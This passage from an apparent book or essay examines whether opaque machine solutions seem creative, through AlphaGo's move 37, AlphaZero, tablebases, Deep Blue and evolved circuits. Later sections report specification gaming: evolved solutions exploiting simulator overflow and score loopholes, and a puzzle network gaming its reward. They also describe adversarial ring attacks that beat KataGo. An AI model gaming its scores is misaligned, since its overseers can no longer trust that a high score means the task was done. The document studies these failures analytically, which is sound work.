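People who are reluctant to see a mind behind a machine's work might do so in a suitable setting. In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson (2022) use the term "Lovelace effect" for situations in which users perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative, and they argue that such perceptions never depend on the technology alone. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki et al. (2025) trace the theory to an older idea in psychology that people apply the social habits they use with humans to computers that behave like humans.

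Natale and Henrickson's main case is AICAN, an image generator designed by Ahmed Elgammal and his collaborators at Rutgers University. For an exhibition at a New York gallery in 2019, Elgammal trained it on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. The gallery put several pictures in wooden frames and gave them titles such as *Faceless Portrait of a Merchant*. The publicity named AICAN as Elgammal's collaborator, and prints sold for between $6,000 and $18,000. Elgammal noticed that people had been slower to accept the images as art when he showed them at technology venues.

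That is suggestive, but art galleries and technology fairs attract different people, and no one assigned the visitors at random. Natale and Henrickson also mention that viewers warmly received AICAN's work when they didn't know a computer had made it. Those viewers may have thought the pictures were creative, but they weren't attributing creativity to a machine.

The authors apply the same idea to AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, where a person sat at the board and placed the program's stones. They think this encouraged people to see the machine and the human player as interchangeable. Perhaps it did, and it may have made spectators more willing to discuss the program's creativity. But the same person placed all of AlphaGo's stones, so this arrangement can't explain why move 37 in particular became famous.

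### Chess players who can check the answer

Chess is better suited than art to studying what experts admire, because a player can verify that a surprising move wins. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They then trained one network further, rewarding it for positions whose solution was both unique and counter-intuitive. A solution counted as unique if its estimated winning chances were far above those of the next-best move. They measured counter-intuitiveness mainly by how deep the chess program Stockfish had to search before it first found the solution, and tuned this measure on 84 positions they had sorted by hand. The extra training raised the share of positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%.

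Feng and colleagues in effect rewarded the network for solutions that are hard to see, but this alone did not produce good puzzles. The network learned to repeat one high-scoring position, to fill the board with extra queens, and to give the defender pointless checks that made the position harder for Stockfish without making it more interesting. They had to add penalties for repetition and extra pieces. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a follow-up that lets users request puzzles on particular themes, also reports that such scores are easy to raise if the puzzles are allowed to become less varied.

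Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, in random order on a scale from 0 to 3. The table gives their average ratings and standard deviations.

| Source of the puzzles | Creativity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 ± 0.39 | 2.60 ± 0.33 |
| Machine-made, chosen by people | 2.48 ± 0.25 | 2.39 ± 0.15 |
| Machine-made, chosen by score | 2.10 ± 0.37 | 2.59 ± 0.24 |
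| Lichess | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 2.41 ± 0.34 |

Experienced players picked the machine-made puzzles from the 50 highest-scoring positions on each theme. These puzzles beat the book puzzles on creativity by only 0.09, which is much smaller than the spread of the ratings, so the result is best read as a tie. The machine's puzzles scored 0.38 lower without the players' selection and fell behind the book puzzles. In their acknowledgements, Feng and colleagues thank the raters for feedback from several rating tasks that helped direct the project, so some of the eight raters may have been judging puzzles they had helped to shape.

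The difficulty ratings are more informative about opacity. The puzzles that the players found most creative were, on average, the easiest. The machine's puzzles chosen by score were about as difficult as the ones from books, but the players found them less creative. One would not expect this if experts called a solution creative because they struggled to understand it. But the comparison uses only four averages, and all 40 puzzles had already passed the test for counter-intuitive solutions, so the players never compared counter-intuitive solutions with obvious ones.

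DeepMind also sent a booklet of the puzzles to three well-known chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, who knew that a machine had made the puzzles. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that the three rarely agreed on which were best, and that only one puzzle impressed them all. In it, White gives check with a rook, leaving both rooks open to capture. Black takes one. White quietly moves the queen into the corner instead of saving the other rook, and Black takes that too. White's queen then comes up the long diagonal and joins a bishop in an attack that Black can't stop, while guarding against the black queen's checks.

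The reviewers had a full solution explanation and still found the puzzle beautiful. Levitt praised the paradox of the sacrifice and the geometry of the long queen move, and Avni pointed out that the queen attacks and defends at once. None of them had a process explanation, so the network's opacity could still have influenced their opinion. But they don't seem to have been easily impressed. They found some of the other puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and Levitt thought the endgame positions were "not yet at a prize-winning level".

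### An experiment that would isolate opacity

None of these studies varied only what people knew about how a machine reached its answer. Researchers could do this with chess positions in which a program with human-written rules, like the Stockfish of 2016, and a program with a learned network choose the same move. Every participant would know that a computer chose the move. Half would be told that its programmers can account for each step of the calculation, and half that nobody can read the network behind it. Both descriptions would be true, and the move would be equally new and good for both groups.

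Some participants in each half would also get a note explaining why the move works or fails, while the rest would get an equally long note on something irrelevant. This would separate the effect of not understanding the system from the effect of not understanding the solution. The set should include strange blunders as well as strong moves, because participants can also learn from a note how good a move is. Commentators thought move 37 was a mistake, so a good explanation at the time would probably have raised their opinion of it.

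Participants would then rate each move separately for surprise, quality and creativity. If an unreadable system makes its output look more creative, people who read about the network should give higher creativity ratings to both strong moves and blunders, even when they have the note. If people are impressed because the move itself baffles them, the notes should lower the creativity ratings of strong moves but not their quality ratings.

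Such effects could easily be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each, or roughly twice as many as took part in Messingschlager and Appel's larger experiment. The two descriptions would also differ in another way, because people wrote the first program's chess knowledge while the network learned its own. Participants might reasonably give a machine more credit for what it had learned. Using a learned network in both descriptions would remove this difference, but researchers would first have to find out why a network chose a particular move.

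## Game records: moves that experts could not explain at first

Experts commented on move 37 live, and stronger programs have since analyzed the same position. Few other surprising machine solutions have such a good record of what people thought at the time and whether they were right.

### Move 37 on the board

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures enemy stones by completely surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. It takes fewer stones to fence off a corner or a side than part of the centre, because the edge of the board already forms part of the boundary, so players count lines inwards from the edge. Traditionally, players use the third line to claim territory along the side and the fourth line to trade some of that territory for influence over the centre.

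On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black and broke with custom several times. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) listed the unusual moves the same day. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, whereas professionals would first have extended their position along the bottom. Move 15 was a "peep", a threat to cut between two enemy stones, which players usually save until much later in the game.

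Lee Sedol had a white stone on the fourth line on the right-hand side. AlphaGo placed move 37 diagonally next to it, on the fifth line, one line closer to the centre. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the enemy stone towards the edge, so the opponent usually gets territory along the side and the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Shoulder hits against third-line stones are common. A shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone gives the opponent an extra line of territory, which professionals thought was too much.

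Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, was commentating in English. He put the stone on his display board, then moved it elsewhere because he assumed someone had relayed the move incorrectly. In a forum discussion that day, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player mentioned comments that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, though it may not have been this one. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). He lost, and told reporters that he was "speechless" and had never felt ahead (*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, American Go E-Journal, 2016).

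David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised "us, its makers" as well as the Go community. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." After the match, Google announced that its data put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

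### How AlphaGo chose the move

The 2016 version of AlphaGo used a policy network to assign each move a prior probability and a separate value network to estimate the chance of winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from 160,000 games, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. A move's prior is therefore also an estimate of how likely a strong human is to play it, which is presumably where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from. That figure would be hard to check, because such a move would appear only a few times in tens of thousands of similar positions.

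In each simulation, or imagined line of play, AlphaGo chose moves by the same *Q* + *U* rule as AlphaGo Zero. Written out in full, the quantity it compared for each move *a* was

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to this move, *N* is the number of visits to all the moves available in the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Because of the square root, a move's bonus keeps growing while the search visits other moves.

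Suppose only two moves are worth considering, a usual one with a prior of 0.5 and an odd one with a prior of 0.0001, and their values are equal. If *c* = 1 and every simulation so far has gone to the usual move, the bonuses are as follows.

| Simulations so far | Bonus of the usual move | Bonus of the odd move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0495 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0158 | 0.0032 |
| 5,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 (just ahead) |

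The search first tries the odd move after about 5,000 simulations, when 1 + *N*(*a*) for the usual move exceeds 0.5/0.0001. The constant and the square root don't affect this threshold, since they multiply both bonuses equally. If other moves of equal value share the rest of the prior probability, they also use simulations, and the search first tries the odd move after nearly 10,000 simulations.

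If the two values stay equal, the odd move will get only about one visit in 5,000, and AlphaGo will never choose it, since AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. But if the odd move's value turns out to be only 0.01 higher, which is half a percentage point in the chance of winning, the search will keep returning to it, and it will catch up with the usual move after another 5,000 simulations or so.

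These numbers only illustrate the rule. The published version of AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's probabilities before searching, so the prior in the match may not have been exactly 1 in 10,000. Google's announcement also doesn't give the value the search found. The example shows that a small advantage can overcome such a low prior in a long search, although Bailey reasons that the value must have been very high. Bailey more convincingly infers that the move's high value probably came from the value network, which DeepMind trained on games of self-play. AlphaGo also judged positions by quickly playing games out to the end, but it learned how to do this from human games. Bailey adds that a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have learned to value such a move, because chance plays a part in training.

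AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, would first have exchanged one other pair of moves and then played move 37 too. KataGo learned mainly from self-play, and one of its recent networks gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. So finding the move doesn't require a deep search. AlphaGo needed one because its policy network had learned from people, who didn't play such moves.

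KataGo's analysis also makes the move look less important. The estimated chances of winning hardly change around move 37, Lee's reply was sound, and both players had other moves that were about as good. This suggests that move 37 was a good move but that AlphaGo could have won without it, although DeepMind describes it as "pivotal".

The selection rule gives part of a process explanation. It shows how AlphaGo could play a move to which its own policy network gave a very low probability, but not what the value network was responding to on the board. Researchers have since tried to find out what such networks respond to by probing the network of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The rule is even less useful as a solution explanation, because a player who learns that one number exceeded another still doesn't know why the move is good. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) quotes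 the mathematician Attila Egri-Nagy and the Go professional Antti Törmänen, who write that Go programs can offer no reason for a move beyond an estimated chance of winning and perhaps an estimated score.

### What Go players added

Kierulf had a partial explanation within a day. The early peep at move 15 had looked premature because Black had no support along the bottom. AlphaGo added a stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the plan work and left Black with ten points of territory there. This explanation is about the stones on the board, so a player can check it by replaying the game.

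In September 2016, DeepMind published much longer commentaries by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, and two of China's strongest professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016) reports in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* that they covered the five games with Lee and three that AlphaGo had played against itself. Even these experts sometimes could judge a move but not explain it. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan's commentary on one of the self-play games, he asks Gu and Zhou about an unusual early exchange, and they tell him only that it loses nothing.

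Professionals also disagreed about what AlphaGo had achieved in game 2. A viewer's comment on *AlphaGo to Zero*, a later video in which Redmond reviews the game, recalls the Japanese professional Takao Shinji saying that a fight along the bottom clearly favoured White, and that he could hardly see what AlphaGo was trying to do. The viewer had felt the same, and found Redmond's account of how Black could squeeze White from the centre the most persuasive. This is only one person's recollection, but the disagreement would not be surprising. The sequences that follow move 37 are fairly easy to read, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting position will favour Black fifty or a hundred moves later. A commentator can say that Black's wall is worth more than White's territory, but that will only convince players who already judge walls in the same way.

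Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think a program's suggestions are most useful to a player who could have had the idea but missed a key later move. More often, they say, a suggestion depends on the program's superior evaluation of the whole board, which is hard to put into human terms. Move 37 seems to be mostly of this second kind, despite Kierulf's explanation.

What professionals first learned from AlphaGo was too vague to tell them when to play a shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone and when not to. In comments that DeepMind (2017) collected, Zhou says that AlphaGo's play makes players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". This encourages players to experiment, but it isn't a transferable principle for choosing moves.

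### Lee's move 78

Three days after move 37, in game 4, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely. Google gives the chance of anyone playing it as 1 in 10,000. Lee had the white stones and was following a plan he had been trying since game 2, which was to take territory early, let AlphaGo build up a large area and then invade it at the last minute. At move 78, he wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre. Gu Li called it a "God's move", according to *A Divine move in recent times?* (Shenzao, 2016). AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move and lost after 180 moves, as the American Go E-Journal reported.

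The selection rule helps to explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for this move. AlphaGo's search applied the same rule to the opponent's moves, but positions further down a line of play got only some of the simulations. If the search reached the position before move 78 only a few hundred times, a reply with a prior of 0.0001 would probably have got no visits. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from the time, one player made the same connection after hearing Hassabis give the figure in an interview.

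But this doesn't explain AlphaGo's mistake at move 79. Lee had already played his move, so its prior no longer mattered and AlphaGo could use its whole search on the reply. Hassabis wrote during the match that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87. So AlphaGo's evaluation of the position was wrong even after Lee had played the move.

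Garlock (2016) recounts in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond reviewed the game carefully and was convinced by the following day that the move "didn't actually work". Players on the forum also looked for a refutation. apetresc (2016) asked whether Black could have answered on a neighbouring point and left White with nothing better than a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. White would probably have lost that fight.

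If Redmond is right, the most admired human move of the match was unsound, and it won only because AlphaGo misjudged it and answered badly. It can still be creative in Boden's sense, because setting a very strong opponent an unexpected problem has value in a real game. Lee said little about where the idea came from, telling reporters that it was the only move he could see.

DeepMind describes move 78 as just as unlikely and inventive as move 37. But an unlikely move is not necessarily a good one, since no strong player would consider most of the legal moves in any Go position. Later in game 4, AlphaGo lost its remaining chances by playing a series of bad moves that were as hard to explain as move 37 and came from the same networks and search.

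### AlphaZero's chess

In chess, AlphaZero became known for its style of play rather than for a single move. Chess players measure material by counting a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Human players usually sacrifice material because they can see checkmate or a gain a few moves later. AlphaZero often sacrificed material with no such return in sight. Silver told *MIT Technology Review* about a game in which it gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while its opponent, Stockfish, evaluated its own position as easily winning.

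Two English players, grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan, described this style in *Game Changer* (2019). Sadler was later one of the three experts who reviewed DeepMind's booklet of machine-made puzzles. The two went through more than two thousand of AlphaZero's games, looked for recurring patterns, and named and explained each one. In their account, AlphaZero gives less weight to material than to how freely each side's pieces can move. It will give up a pawn to open a line for a rook, or to leave an enemy bishop stuck behind its own pawns for the rest of the game.

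Another of their themes is the march of the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. Beginners learn not to push this pawn early, because doing so does nothing for the centre. AlphaZero often pushed it all the way to the sixth rank, next to the enemy king's shelter. Suppose Black's king has castled on the right-hand side and the pawn directly in front of it has moved up one square. White's pawn now guards the square that Black's pawn left. The king can't step there, and if White's queen safely reaches that square, the result is usually checkmate. Black's pieces have to guard against this for the rest of the game, so they are less free to act elsewhere. The advance can be worth a pawn even if nothing comes of it for thirty moves.

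That is a good solution explanation and nearly a transferable principle, because a club player can look for the same pattern in her own games. But it doesn't show what happened inside AlphaZero. Sadler and Regan found themes in the games, and a network could produce games that fit a theme without representing that theme internally. Researchers have since tried to extract concepts directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to grandmasters.

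A convincing commentary can also be wrong about the chess. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay written during the match with Lee, points out that chess programs have found many errors in classic game commentaries. Selected examples can mislead too. In a match of 1,000 games that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 games and drew the other 839. A dozen wins in which AlphaZero pushed its rook's pawn show that the plan can work, but a reader would also need to see the draws and losses with that plan to learn how often it works.

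### Endgame tablebases

One might think that these moves are hard to explain because they came from a learned network. But endgame tablebases contain solutions that are much harder to explain, and the programs that make them involve no learning at all. A programmer builds a tablebase by working backwards:

1. The program lists every possible arrangement of a few given pieces, with each side to move, and marks those that are already checkmate.
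2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new. All the remaining positions are draws.

The program also records *D*(*s*), the number of turns left before checkmate in position *s*. This is 1 plus the smallest *D* that the winning side can reach when it is to move, or 1 plus the largest *D* that the losing side can reach when it is to move. A student could learn the method in an afternoon. It gives exact answers, whereas a Go program estimates its chance of winning. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that a program with perfect knowledge of Go would report only 0%, 50% or 100%, so any other percentage reflects uncertainty. They call a game strongly solved if we know the perfect result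 for every legal position and can demonstrate moves that lead to it. A tablebase does this for the endings it covers.

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table of perfect play for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks said the queen should win without much trouble. Walter Browne, a several-time US champion, bet that he could beat the table's defence within fifty moves, starting from a position that perfect play wins in 31. He failed because the defence repeatedly used rook moves that no human would have tried. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. So people could learn from the table, at least in this ending.

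Since 1851, chess players had thought that a knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a certain fortress in a corner. In 1983, one of Thompson's tables showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take as many as 66 moves. The attacker drives the defender out of the fortress, chases him across the board and stops him from setting it up again elsewhere. The grandmaster John Nunn later studied the table and divided the win into stages, which gives human players something to aim for even if they can't find every move.

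Endings with more pieces lack such explanations. In 1991, Lewis Stiller calculated the ending of rook and knight against two knights. In the hardest position, the stronger side needs 243 moves to make the capture that leads to a simpler win, and 262 moves to give checkmate. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through one of Stiller's wins and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. For most of the sequence, the kings and knights move around without visible progress. Later tables for seven pieces contain wins of more than 500 moves. Under normal rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so these endings would rarely be won in practice, but the tables' results for perfect play are still correct.

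People have a complete process explanation of these moves and are certain that the moves are right. The table also gives a solution explanation of a kind, since it shows that every defence loses. But this explanation is an enormous list of positions, and nobody has found a shorter one.

### Whether a good move must have a short explanation

Not every good solution has a simple reason behind it for experts to find. A made-up game with just 100 positions, each of which is either a win or not, has 2^100 possible tables of results. There are fewer than 2^51 descriptions of at most 50 binary digits, so fewer than one in 500 trillion of the possible tables have a description that short. Nearly all the tables can be described only slightly more briefly, if at all, than by writing them out.

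Unlike a randomly filled table, the table for any chess ending follows from the four steps above and the rules of chess, which together fit on a page or two. In this sense, a 262-move win does have a short explanation, but nobody could use it without doing a vast amount of calculation. People who ask for the reason behind a move want an explanation that is quick to apply as well as short enough to remember.

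In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that for chess on larger boards, the time any method needs to decide who wins must grow exponentially with the size of the board in the worst cases. No principle can therefore make all such positions easy. This doesn't settle the matter for the ordinary 8 × 8 board, because it has a finite number of positions and someone could in theory list them all. But it is a good reason not to assume that there is always a shortcut.

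Chess players may have given up too early. Two bishops against a knight also seemed impossible to explain until Nunn found stages in it, and someone may yet divide Stiller's win into ten phases, each with a purpose that a player can recognise. Grandmasters' failure to understand the moves doesn't prove that there is nothing to understand. A rule that works in most positions would be useful even if it had many exceptions, as most chess advice does. But each exception makes the rule longer, and players might end up memorising a large part of the table.

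These endings suggest that experts might be unable to explain a machine's move either because they have not yet found the reason, as with two bishops against a knight before 1983, or because there is no reason much shorter than the calculation. Examining the machine's workings would help only if they contained a shorter explanation than the experts had. Move 37 probably falls between these two cases. Kierulf could explain how the stone helped Black's position at the bottom, but the judgement that this was worth the territory it gave White may depend on too many features of the board to put into a sentence.

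### How a move becomes famous

Results over many games show whether a program plays well, but not how good each move was. To find out what move 37 contributed, someone has to compare it with AlphaGo's other options, which in practice means analyzing the position with a stronger program. Such programs evaluate moves much better than people do, but they can be wrong, as amateurs showed when they later beat superhuman Go programs with strange tactics. People can check a single move with certainty only in tablebase endings.

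Move 37 is also a selected example. AlphaGo played about 500 moves against Lee, and people remember this one because it shocked the commentators and AlphaGo then won. If AlphaGo had lost game 2, many of them would probably have kept their first opinion, that the move was a mistake. The move shows that a program can find a good idea that professionals had dismissed, but not how often a program's strange moves turn out to be good.

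Researchers could measure what share of a program's strange moves are good, and how many of the good ones professionals can explain. They could take all of the program's games, including its losses, and pick out every move to which a network trained on human games gives a probability below, say, 1 in 1,000. A stronger program would then grade the moves, and professionals would try to explain them without knowing who had won.

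## Strange solutions that turned out to be faults or loopholes

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov played a six-game rematch in New York against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He was winning the first game when, on move 44, Deep Blue moved a rook for no reason he could see. According to Ubergizmo (2012), he concluded that the machine was playing at a higher level than he was. Kasparov won that game but lost the match.

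Fifteen years later, Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* gave a much less flattering explanation from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers. In a broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014), Campbell says Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would delay defeat as long as possible, but switched to a completely different one at the last second. According to a summary of the book on MacSurfer, a bug left the program unable to pick a move, so it fell back on choosing one at random.

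Campbell helped build Deep Blue and was at the match, so he is a good source on the bug. He is less able to say what Kasparov thought, and said only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Silver went further and argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence. Boyd (2015), who retells the story in a University of Houston radio series, thinks nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

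People also disagree about which move unsettled Kasparov. The journalist Klint Finley writes that it came at the end of game 1 or the beginning of game 2, depending on who tells the story. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". That can't be the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing game 1. Some versions of the story probably combine a bug in one game with admiration for a move in another. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* says the shock came in game 2, where Kasparov resigned a position he might have drawn. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* tells readers to judge the story of the rook move for themselves and includes John Nunn's analysis from 1997.

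If Kasparov did reason as Silver believes, his mistake was understandable. Deep Blue could calculate far more than he could, so some of its best moves were bound to baffle him. But a random move would have baffled him too. A baffling move is evidence of deep calculation only if deep calculation produces such moves more often than faults do, and Kasparov could not know how often Deep Blue malfunctioned.

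### Thompson's circuit

A baffling solution can still work. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex designed an electronic circuit using an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random designs, scores them, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the resulting circuit.

Thompson used a chip on which software can rewire the components, called cells. The circuit could occupy a corner of 10 × 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 binary digits determined what each cell did with the signals from its neighbours. It had to tell apart tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal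 in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure waves that last roughly 100,000 times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

The algorithm worked as follows:

1. It generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order.
3. It scored the string by how much the average output differed between the two tones.
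4. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, favouring parents with high scores and changing an average of 2.7 digits in each.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

Even this simple score had a loophole. A useless circuit that connected its input directly to its output earned a few points, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The population got stuck on such circuits until Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones without any visible error.

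Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on one. He then held cells at constant values, one after another, and released a cell only if performance suffered. Only 32 cells mattered, and some had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

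Later tests explained part of this. The unconnected cells are on or next to the path of signals whose timing is critical, and they seem to alter the delays slightly. But the researchers could not explain the core of the circuit. It responds to how long each high part of the wave lasts, yet they detected no activity in the chip during that time. Within 200 billionths of a second after the high part ended, the output was correct for its length. The effect didn't appear in a simulation, or in a copy of the circuit they built from separate small chips. They guessed that some unknown part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge, but could not confirm it.

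The circuit has a reputation for being fragile. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that it worked only at the laboratory's specific temperatures. But Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the whole range of about 10°C that the chip's temperature had covered during the experiment. When he put a 60-watt bulb near the chip, or opened all the windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones began to flicker briefly to the wrong voltage. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another design from the final generation was nearly perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

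Whether this circuit is brilliant or defective depends on what it is for. It is extremely small, and on its own chip at room temperature it does exactly what Thompson asked, but a manufacturer who needed a million copies couldn't use it. To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures, so that no design could do well by depending on the quirks of one chip.

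### Results that looked too good

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms for stories about surprising results, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Like move 37, these are selected examples, but they include two cases that looked almost the same until someone investigated them.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was trying to evolve software that would control the brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. A landing plane hooks a cable, and the software sets how hard to press on the two drums attached to the cable. He expected to need many generations, but almost immediately got nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the algorithm, so he began to suspect the physics simulator. It stored the force on the plane in a limited amount of memory, and numbers that were too large rolled over to zero. The solutions braked so violently that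 the simulator recorded no force, but they would have been disastrous in a real landing.

Babak Hodjat had a similar surprise while testing a computing platform on a problem in which a program must learn which input signal to pass on. The system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work correctly. He and his colleagues assumed the scoring was wrong, so they ran one of the solutions on every possible case, and it got all of them right. They saw why only after reading the code carefully. The platform evaluated rules in a fixed order, and the solution used that order in place of some of the rules it would otherwise have needed.

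Feldt and Hodjat each had a result that seemed too good, and both reasonably suspected a bug. The scores didn't show which result was sound. Hodjat's problem had few enough cases to test them all, so he could check his result before he understood it. Feldt had to find out how his solutions got their scores.

Sometimes the result is clearly real, but the score doesn't match people's idea of success. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they used an algorithm to search in a simulator for the fastest way to walk with each combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot ever touching the ground, but the algorithm found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. They were delighted, since a robot with broken feet might need to walk that way.

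In 1994, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would evolve limbs or slither like snakes. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. This broke no law of physics, but it was a loophole because Sims wanted creatures that could travel, and these could only fall once.

A result can both reveal a fault and be an invention. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target when they noticed that the evolution was taking five times as long as before. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The networks still got the arm to its target by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

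### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs such as KataGo consistently beat the best human players, which makes it easy to trust even their strangest moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that trust by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could see the network's output for any position but not its parameters.

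The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

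The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. Its strategy succeeds only because of a fault in the opponent, much as Lee's move 78 did if Redmond is right about it. But people can learn the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading Go programs.

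KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried a more thorough repair. Over nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. The table shows how often adversaries won. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits a move.

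| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unrepaired | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, unrepaired | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, still more training | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
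| After nine rounds of repair | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so deeper search is hardly a practical defense. The repairs did help somewhat, since attacks on the repaired versions tended to work less well when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's network design was to blame, but ring attacks beat that program too. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays equal opponents may never have to learn about such rings.

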